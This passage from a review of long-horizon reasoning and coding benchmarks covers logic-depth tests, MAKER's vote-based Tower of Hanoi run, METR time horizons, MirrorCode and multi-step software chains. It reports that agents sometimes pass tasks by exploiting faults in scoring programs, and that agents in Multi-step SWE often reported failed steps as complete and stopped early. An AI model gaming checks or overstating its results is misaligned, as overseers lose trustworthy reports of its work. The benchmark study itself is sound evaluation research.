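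The depth of a problem is the largest number of rules between the question and a fact. The test had 200 problems at each even depth from 0 to 22. Half were provable, and in the other half the researchers changed one necessary fact so that the proof failed. Guessing would therefore score 50%. Only one rule could prove each statement, so the models never had to choose between rules.

All eight models did well on shallow problems, but most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with the best model until depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate until depth 16 and still scored 67% at depth 20.

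Depth understates how much work these problems involve. Most rules have more than one condition, so the proof branches at nearly every level, and every rule and fact in the program is necessary. The median problem at depth 10 takes about 2,500 tokens and probably contains more than a hundred rules and facts. At depth 22 it takes 62,000 tokens and probably contains several thousand, so failing at that depth doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't follow a procedure of 22 steps.

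As problems got deeper, most models answered "unprovable" more often. Al-Negheimish and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models default to "unprovable" when the chain is too long, but scattered mistakes would also produce this pattern. A proof needs every fact, so a model that overlooks one will call a provable statement unprovable, but it will still be right about a statement that really is unprovable.

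The models' explanations fit this account quite well. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 often began a proof correctly and then wrongly claimed that a necessary fact was missing. It recognized 84 of the 100 unprovable statements as unprovable, but identified the missing fact in only 34 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified 91 of the unprovable statements correctly but also rejected 97 of the 100 provable ones, for an overall score of 47%. In its traces, it identified the missing fact for only 11% of the statements it correctly judged unprovable.

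The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models. This limit explains many of the failures of the two Qwen3.5 models, which ran out of tokens before answering even at depth 10. It doesn't directly explain the other models' failures, because they finished and gave wrong answers. At depth 10 the limit was about 25 times the length of the program. It could have mattered more at depth 22, where copying out the program once would have taken nearly all of the 64,000 tokens. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might raise scores at the greatest depths. However, most models' chains of thought stopped growing as the problems got deeper, so some might not have used the extra tokens.

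To separate the effects of depth and length, the researchers asked questions of different depths about the same 50 programs. The table shows average scores for four open models.

| Depth of the question | Program only as long as needed | Same long program throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

A question of depth 0 requires only checking whether the program lists a fact. The models' scores fell by nearly 14 points when that fact was in a program of about 2,600 tokens, and by another 17 when they had to follow a chain through the same program. Models therefore both lose their place in large programs and make mistakes along a path, and an ordinary score on long code doesn't separate the two problems.

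### A million moves without an error

If long histories and accumulated mistakes cause most failures, a harness could avoid both by starting afresh at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Its system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

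The model has to give one move per call. The prompt contains the positions of all the disks, the previous move and a simple rule. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk to the next peg, going from the third peg back to the first. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. With two disks, this rule moves the small disk to the second peg, the large disk to the third, and the small disk to the third.

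The model replies with the move and the resulting positions, which the harness passes to the next call. The model doesn't have to keep track of unfinished subtasks, as it would with the recursive method that Shojaee and colleagues supplied. In trials, the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. The prompt for the millionth move is no longer than the prompt for the first, so one would expect this result if earlier failures came largely from long histories.

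MAKER discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without checking whether the move is right. An answer also fails the format check if the positions it gives don't include each of the 20 disks exactly once. A long answer is often a sign of confusion. In one case, the model treated a disk as movable even though the smallest disk was on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit in force at the time. Short answers were wrong about once in 1,000 times, but answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about once in ten.

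Very few answers were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. But it reduced the number of moves for which the first two answers were both wrong. Those moves are the dangerous ones for the last part of the method, which takes a vote among several answers to the same question.

### The arithmetic of voting

For every move, MAKER samples answers from the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose each sampled answer is right with probability p, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree with each other. With k = 3, the right answer can win through the votes right, wrong, right, right, right, which have probability p⁴(1 − p). The opposite series, in which the wrong answer wins, has probability p(1 − p)⁴, so the first series is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely.

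The same is true of every such pair, because the winner always ends up with exactly k more votes than the loser. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. Turning these odds into a probability gives

reliability per step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.998, the odds that a single answer is right are 499 to 1. A lead of two votes raises them to 499², or about 249,000 to 1, and a lead of three to 499³, or about 124 million to 1. The probability of completing the whole puzzle is the reliability per step raised to the power of 1,048,575.

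| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 500 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | about 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |

Without voting, a model this accurate would have a 50% chance of getting through only about 346 moves. A less accurate model needs a somewhat larger lead. With p = 0.99, k would have to be 4 for at least a 95% chance of completing the puzzle, and with p = 0.9 it would have to be 8. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks cost more mainly because they have more steps to vote on.

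Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3. For the first vote on each move, they set the model to always pick the most probable token, and for the others they allowed a little randomness. Three votes per move add up to at least 3.1 million calls. They chose GPT-4.1 mini after testing several models on a sample of moves and estimating what the whole run would cost with each. They estimated that it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. A more expensive reasoning model would have raised the total even if it never made a mistake, because the run needed so many calls.

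### What voting needs

The formula assumes that a wrong answer to a question doesn't make the next answer to the same question more likely to be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, though, one move took 18 votes to decide. If p were 0.998 for every move, that should practically never happen, so p must have been much lower for this one.

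The wrong answers to that question came from misreading which end of a list was the top of a peg. They all moved the same disk but differed on where it ended up, so their votes were split between two wrong answers. That may have helped the right answer win.

A handful of such moves would be enough to ruin the result. If p is 0.6 for a single move, voting with k = 3 gets that move right only 77% of the time, however reliable the other million are. With ten such moves, the chance of completing the puzzle is about 7%. If p is below 0.5 and the wrong answers agree, voting makes things worse, and a larger k makes the wrong answer more likely to win. An average over sampled moves can miss such cases.

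Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3-12B answer each turn of the running sum several times and took a vote, using as many tokens in total as a chain of thought would. Accuracy rose only slightly, probably because the answers all came from the same model reading the same history and so shared too many errors. Voting helped more in L0-Bench, but the gain levelled off beyond 32 to 64 answers, which also suggests that some mistakes recur.

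MAKER also depends on people to divide the task into small steps and supply the rule for each one. Tracing a program nearly meets these conditions, because the program is the rule and each line is a small step. A harness could give each call one line and the current program state, though running the program would be much faster. Fixing a bug or adding a feature also takes planning, and if someone divides the work badly, all the voters will carry out the wrong step. Good solutions can also differ in their wording, and MAKER would count them as different answers because it requires votes to match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge which answers are equivalent, but that judgement can be wrong.

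They did try letting the model divide up a task itself, with votes on how to split it and how to combine the parts. This system, again using GPT-4.1 mini, multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95%. But each product has exactly one correct answer, and schoolbooks explain how to break multiplication into parts.

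## Programming tasks measured by how long they take people

METR, the organisation whose results Ord analysed, measures tasks by how long they take people, because most programming work can't be counted in steps the way a Tower of Hanoi solution can. The agents it tests can run code and use other tools.

### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses a suite of 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. A program scores every result.

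| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | make a tool for testing trades run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors |

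The human times come from more than 800 timed attempts by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and security, with about five years of experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers estimated the time.

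Each agent then tries every task about eight times. The last step is to fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. The fit gives the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

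The table shows this for two imaginary agents that both have a 50% horizon of one hour. Halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success when β = 1, but multiplies them by only 1.5 when β = 0.585.

| Human time | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 0.585 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 89% | 77% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 69% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 40% |
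| 4 hours | 20% | 31% |

The agent with the steeper curve has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The other agent reaches 80% success only on tasks shorter than six minutes, although it does better than the first on tasks of more than an hour.

A horizon measures task length by how long people take, regardless of how long the agent takes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a horizon is not the length of time an agent can work unattended.

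The time horizon also doesn't measure how well a model traces code. Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs by two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o1. They attributed 13 to mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning, the category closest to a tracing error. In 24 runs the agent gave up too early, in 14 it kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in 10 it planned badly or chose the wrong tool. Repeating failed actions caused 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but only 2 of o1's 32, so some of the early growth in time horizons probably came from agents getting better at trying something else when an action failed.

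### From minutes to a working day and beyond

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks in January. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The first five rows below are the uncorrected January estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's interval |
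|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
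| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024 onwards.

The choice of tasks affects these numbers a lot. GPT-5's horizon was 2 h 18 min on the old suite and rose by 55% on the new one, while GPT-4's fell by 35%, though neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing them. It also switched to a different harness, which mattered less. On the old tasks, the switch changed o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, both well within the margins of error.

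### Why the suite can't bound the best models

To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for it to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and only five of those have measured human times, while the rest have estimates. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, for these reasons and because the suite is nearly saturated.

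With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose an agent passes half of the 31 long tasks, and its odds of success fall by a third each time task length doubles. Passing three more would raise its success rate to about 60% and its odds from 1 to 1.5, which would double its estimated horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR, who stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

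Cheating makes this worse, because an agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the work. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon depended on how it scored such runs, and METR did not regard the resulting figures as robust. It isn't clear whether to count these runs as successes or failures, because they don't show whether the agent could have done the task honestly. If the three extra passes in the example came from cheating, counting them as failures would halve the horizon again.

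Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks cost more to create as models improve. The people in METR's first study worked 2,529 hours in total, while having four people attempt each of a hundred 40-hour tasks would take 16,000 hours.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tasks as more open-ended and estimated to take people far longer, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on The Information, reports that recent models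 such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and a week-long horizon depends heavily on how well METR estimated the human times.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that a graph based on it doesn't measure reliability at all. He also argues that it is misleading to say Mythos Preview has "broken" the graph, because the existing tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement when the bar is 80% or 95% success.

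METR also publishes 80% horizons. In the original data they doubled every 204 days, about as fast as the 50% horizons, so progress wasn't confined to tasks that agents complete half the time. This only partly answers Marcus, because the 80% horizons are much shorter. The first three rows of the table use the old suite. The first two come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results, and the third comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reads the 80% figure for Mythos Preview from METR's chart.

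| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at least 4 |

Ord's model assumes that an agent fails at a constant rate, which would make its 50% horizon about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. All four ratios are higher than that. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled, while the 80% horizon grew by only seven minutes.

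One explanation is again the mix of tasks, which differ in kind as well as in length. Suppose an agent can't do 16% of tasks, however short they are, and on the rest it fails at a constant rate with a half-life of 6.4 hours. Its 50% horizon would be 4 h 49 min and its 80% horizon 27 minutes, the same as for Claude Opus 4.5. An 80% success rate allows failure on 20% of tasks, and the impossible ones account for 16 of those 20 points, so the agent's success rate falls below 80% even on fairly short tasks. Making such an agent more careful would lengthen its 50% horizon much more than its 80% horizon. To lengthen its 80% horizon substantially, it would have to learn to do some of the tasks it can't do at all.

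The pattern is less clear-cut in real agents, but there is direct evidence that the kind of task matters as well as its length. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks that take people the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models. They also scored the longer tasks for 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones.

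Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data by fitting a curve, rather than a straight line, to the relationship between how long tasks take people and how difficult they are for models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty climbs steadily after that. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The curve predicted results left out of the fitting better than the straight line did. The flat stretch also makes the 80% horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 harder to interpret, because all three lie within it, and a slight change in success rate there can change the horizon by many minutes.

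Chance probably also contributed to the ratio of 10.7. The old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 21 hours. The other ratios are close to the range of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models.

None of this gives a horizon at the reliability Marcus has in mind. Extending METR's type of curve to 99% success would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure results from the curve's shape and isn't a useful estimate. Kwa and colleagues say they have too few tasks to measure a horizon even at 95%. Measuring one at 99% would also require nearly faultless tasks, since a perfect agent can't score 99% if more than one task in a hundred is broken. For the January suite, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing,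 their scoring contained errors, or agents could easily cheat on them.

The November measurements include work that is harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning helps most on tasks where a program can check for success.

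METR has also tried measuring difficulty in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which agents had up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement had taken people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work at $150 an hour, though it called this very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. Most of the volunteers' hours had gone into ideas that didn't work, so the human time for a task like this largely reflects the search for an idea, whereas in the data-conversion task it mostly reflects known kinds of work.

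### Whose time is it?

Nathan Witkin's main objections in *Against the METR graph* are that the tasks are contrived and that METR estimated how long they take people from a small, biased sample of its own peers.

METR concedes much of the first point, and Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves less room for judgement. The agents don't deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes are penalized in very few tasks. The instructions can also be unusually complete, though much of the work of programming is finding out what they should contain. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and Ernest Davis, reports that one task, in which the agent has to process payments and catch duplicates across time zones and currencies, has a 3,000-word specification.

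METR replies that agents improved at a similar rate on the messier half of its tasks. On the real software problems of SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled faster, about every 70 days. This supports the claim that agents are improving at realistic work, but it doesn't show that they do it as well as they do METR's tasks. For instance, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

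The second objection matters more for a comparison with the best programmers. Leaving aside the shortest tasks, people made 558 timed attempts and succeeded in 286, about three or four successes for each task with a measured time. Counting only the successes leaves out anyone who would have needed longer, which could make the human times too short. METR's professionals also failed nearly half the time, so a 50% success rate is not such a low standard when agents are compared with them. An agent that does as well as these people could still fall far short of a programmer who nearly always succeeds.

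The professionals also had no prior knowledge of the particular task. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

If the same factors hold for longer work, a 12-hour horizon in contractor time corresponds to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes for a maintainer. The contractors presumably spent most of the extra time learning where things are and which parts of the program affect each other. An agent also has to learn this on each unfamiliar project, but it can read far faster than a person. Contractor time is therefore the better guide to what an agent can do for someone new to the code, while a company choosing between an agent and its own maintainer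 for a job needs the maintainer time.

Even a maintainer is not necessarily the best human, and METR's tasks have no timings from top programmers either.

Kwa and colleagues argue that the trend remains informative even if their absolute measurements are wrong by a factor of ten. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so it would shift the date at which agents reach a given task length by about two years if the length doubles every seven months, or by just over a year if it doubles every four. This argument works for forecasting, provided that the error stays the same size. It doesn't help compare agents with the best programmers now, because a factor of ten could change the result.

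### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, uses much larger tasks. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for compression and cryptography. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including in tests the agent never sees.

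Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Newer models have come out since the test, so the best agents at the end of 2026 would probably score higher than 56%.

The most impressive result is for gotree, a toolkit for biologists with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks (80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week). Even the low end is five times the 16-hour time horizon that METR reported for Mythos Preview. A time horizon is an average over many tasks and gotree is one success, so the two results are compatible. The wide range also shows how uncertain estimates of human time are for tasks this long.

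Reimplementing a program without its source code suits an agent. The original program fully defines what the new one should do, so nobody has to interpret a vague request, and any difference in output reveals a mistake that the agent can fix. The agent can't trace the original's code paths because it doesn't have the code, but it may have to trace those of its own program to find out why the output differs.

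No model solved any of the largest tasks. One run on one of these tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, while many other programming benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task. Token limits, which complicated many of the earlier tests, are therefore a less likely explanation for these failures, although a still larger budget might have helped.

Agents that didn't fully rebuild a program typically still passed 90% or more of its tests, but the solve rate counts only programs that pass every test. An engineer's first version of a 16,000-line program would very likely fail some of these tests too, though nobody has had people attempt the tasks under the same conditions. The remaining failures may not matter if they only affect a rare formatting option, but a wrong result from a common command could make the program worthless.

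The agents may also have benefited from memorized code, since the original programs are open source and could have been in the models' training data. Epoch AI's first checks suggest that "the results were not dominated by memorization", but it can't rule out that memorization contributed. It has published 22 of the programs as 132 tasks in six programming languages, apparently one task per language for each program. An agent that has to write in a different language can't copy remembered code directly, though it could reuse the original's structure. Programs whose source has never been public, such as a company's internal tools, would give a cleaner test.

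## Programming projects where each change builds on the last

An agent that rebuilds an existing program, as in MirrorCode, works towards one fixed target and can keep correcting its code until it stops. In most programming projects, though, requests arrive one after another, and each change has to fit the code left by earlier ones. A mistake or a poor design choice can therefore stay hidden until a later request depends on it.

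One problem in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts with a request for a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Four later requests add, in order, support for JavaScript and C++, searching by code structure, automatic fixes, and support for three more languages. The agent doesn't know the later requests in advance. If it writes Python-specific logic throughout its first version, it may pass every test at that stage and then have to rewrite much of the code twice, so testing the first version wouldn't reveal the problem.

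### Sixty-nine chains of requests

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents 69 chains of this kind, each with 5 to 15 steps on one codebase. In one, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of Lua, a small programming language, and then upgrades it version by version to 5.5. Other chains add features to a database, move an old web application to newer versions of its framework, or make a library faster one group of functions at a time.

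The agent has two to four hours for each step. Some steps require a lot of code. The reference solution for the first step of a PHP interpreter, for example, has about 37,000 lines. After each step, hidden tests check the new requirements and, in most chains, the behaviour that earlier steps established. A step passes only if it passes every check, and a chain is solved only if every step passes. The agent can fix an old mistake in a later step, but the earlier step still counts as failed.

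Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each chain, using the highest reasoning setting that each harness supported.

| Model | Attempts that solved the chain | Chains solved at least once in four attempts | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
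| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 15.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% | 8.7% | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% | 5.8% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 chains were not solved by any model, including 16 of the 20 that take a program through successive versions of a standard or tool. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 11.6% to 25.7%, so its small lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is weak evidence that it is better at these tasks.

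In the 18 chains about speed, a step passes only if the agent's code achieves a bigger speedup than the reference solution. In 88% of the failed steps, the code gave the right output but wasn't fast enough. Claude Opus 5.5 still solved these chains more often than the other 51, in 34.7% of attempts compared with about 13%.

### Why 18.5% doesn't mean 84% per step

If every chain had ten steps and each step succeeded or failed independently, an 18.5% solve rate would require about 84.5% accuracy per step. But Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 56.8% of its steps. If steps were independent, it would have a 1% chance of completing a chain of eight, the median length, and less than half that for a chain of ten. It did far better because its successes were concentrated in certain attempts.

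The results for individual steps confirm this. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. The models' combined solve rate was 8.7%, higher than the step averages would predict. Agents passed about 40% of first steps, and passing seven more at 70.2% each would give a solve rate of about 3%. The 70.2% is an average over easy and hard chains and strong and weak models, and a strong model on an easy chain does much better.

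Many attempts also fail at the beginning. In the first fifth of a chain, Claude Opus 5.5 had passed every step so far in 54.7% of cases, and by the last fifth this had fallen to 19.2%. That decline implies that roughly 85% of the remaining attempts passed each step. The 84% figure therefore fairly describes attempts that get past the opening, but the opening is much harder, probably because the first step of many chains requires a complete working system.

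In one chain, models write a program that processes Ethereum transactions, then add the changes from 13 upgrades to that blockchain's rules. Nine models made 36 attempts, and between 3 and 16 attempts passed each step. If the steps were independent, an attempt would have about a 1 in 30 million chance of passing all 14 at these rates. Three attempts did so, two by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-6.1 Sol. These were also the only attempts that passed the thirteenth step.

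The gap between 70.2% and 14.1% could have several causes. Some chains are too hard for some models from start to finish. A later step may need a component that the agent failed to build earlier. Because most of the tests recheck old behaviour, one unrepaired fault can also make every later step fail, even if the new work is correct. To separate these causes, researchers would have to start each step from a correct solution to the previous steps, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work.

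### Starting from a correct history

*CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with shorter chains. It arranges 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long. The fixes within each chain overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. In one condition, the agent starts each bug with the project developers' correct fixes for all earlier bugs in place. In the other, it starts from its own earlier fixes, whether or not they are correct.

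The models tested were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The success rates are averages from runs with a harness that summarises long conversations.

| Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the developers' earlier fixes | 58.0% | 66.0% | 68.4% |
| with the agent's own earlier fixes | 60.0% | 35.4% | 20.6% |

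The third bug was if anything easier than the first with a correct history, but success on it was 70% lower with the agent's own history, the steepest drop among the three harness settings. The drop was 59% with a harness that kept the whole conversation. Over all bugs, models and settings, success fell from 58.9% to 36.5%.

However, the average share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug fell only slightly, from 20.0% to 17.0%. In the setting shown in the table, agents fixed every bug in about 19% of chains and the third bug in 20.6%. So an agent that fixed the third bug had nearly always fixed the first two, and it almost never fixed the third after an earlier failure. If fixes that passed their tests had often made later bugs harder to fix, the share of fully solved chains should have dropped much further.

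How the benchmark scores later bugs may explain part of this. Each bug comes with tests that already passed at that point in the project's real history and must keep passing. Since the bugs in a chain share code, these may include the tests for an earlier fix. An agent that missed the first bug but handled the other two correctly could then fail all three, while a development team would count only one bug as open.

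Jin and colleagues also found that, with the plain harness, 48% of failures on the second or third bug were ones the same model avoided when it had a correct history. Some of these may be due to chance, since a model can solve a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next. In 40% of the cases they examined, a test that should have kept passing failed. In another 25%, the new bug remained unfixed, and in 34%, the agent produced no usable change.

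Where Jin and colleagues could trace the problem to a single shared file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as too much. In one project, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later test then failed, although the agent had made the right change for that bug. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't always the agent's fault, because the bug report may not have mentioned what the later tests would need.

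Forgetting earlier requests doesn't seem to be the main problem. When the agent kept its conversation from one bug to the next, including the earlier bug reports, its average success rate was 36.9%, compared with 36.5% when it started a new conversation for each bug. Only GPT-5.5 clearly benefited, rising from 42.2% to 46.8%. The saved conversation also contained the agent's earlier mistakes, so the result gives no sign that self-conditioning lowered scores overall. But this isn't a clean test, because the mistakes were in the code either way.

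### Stopping early and reporting success

Lack of time explains few of the failures in Multi-step SWE. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the typical failed step used about a quarter to a third of the available time, leaving well over an hour unused. Failed attempts also took about as long as successful attempts by the same model at the same step.

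Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the final messages from a sample of 2,157 steps without telling it which model had written them or whether each step had passed.

| Final message | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| reports the step as complete and names no problem | 52% |
| names a failing check or missing feature | 26% |
| gives the time limit as the reason for stopping | 3% |
| no final report | 19% |

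Agents also gave an unqualified report of success for 73% of the steps that did pass. Such a report is therefore weak evidence, raising the probability of a pass from 35% to 43%. Reports from Claude Opus 5.5 are more useful, raising it from 57% to 74%, while those from Grok 4.7 raise it from 14% to 18%. The behavior of agents that named a problem is harder to understand, because they typically had 66 minutes left to work on it.

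Many of the false reports are probably honest in that the agent's own checks had passed. While trying to build a web page layout engine, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every visible test but got the size of certain boxes wrong. Two of the visible tests covered the layout of such boxes, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. Tests the agent writes may not help either, since they contain the same misreading of the requirements as the code. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although the official specification was in its workspace.

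Successful and failed attempts at the same step differed mainly in what they compared their work with. In a chain about encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent test program from material on the machine and fixed the faults the program revealed. Gemini 4 Argon checked its work against only one existing implementation and failed the step. In another chain, two agents upgraded a component without being asked, which changed the replies to two web requests. One compared its program with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. The other, GPT-6 Astra, didn't notice the difference and failed.

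Better tests alone wouldn't have prevented some errors, because the agents saw evidence of them and dismissed it. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program returned an invalid number where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because code from the previous step did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

### Code that gets harder to change

Orlanski and colleagues used SlopCodeBench to test whether agents' code gets worse as requests accumulate. The latest version has 36 problems with three to eight requests each, for 196 requests in total. The agents wrote in Python and never saw the tests. Each request started a new conversation, so the agent could learn about earlier requests only from the code.

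The tests covered 15 models: Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, six OpenAI models from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, Composer 2, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and MiniMax M2.7. None completed a whole problem. The scores for single requests, shown here for four of the models, suggest where the models fail.

| Model | Main functions of the new request work | All tests of the new request pass | All tests, old and new, pass |
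|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 60.7% | 26.0% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 20.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 20.9% | 8.2% |

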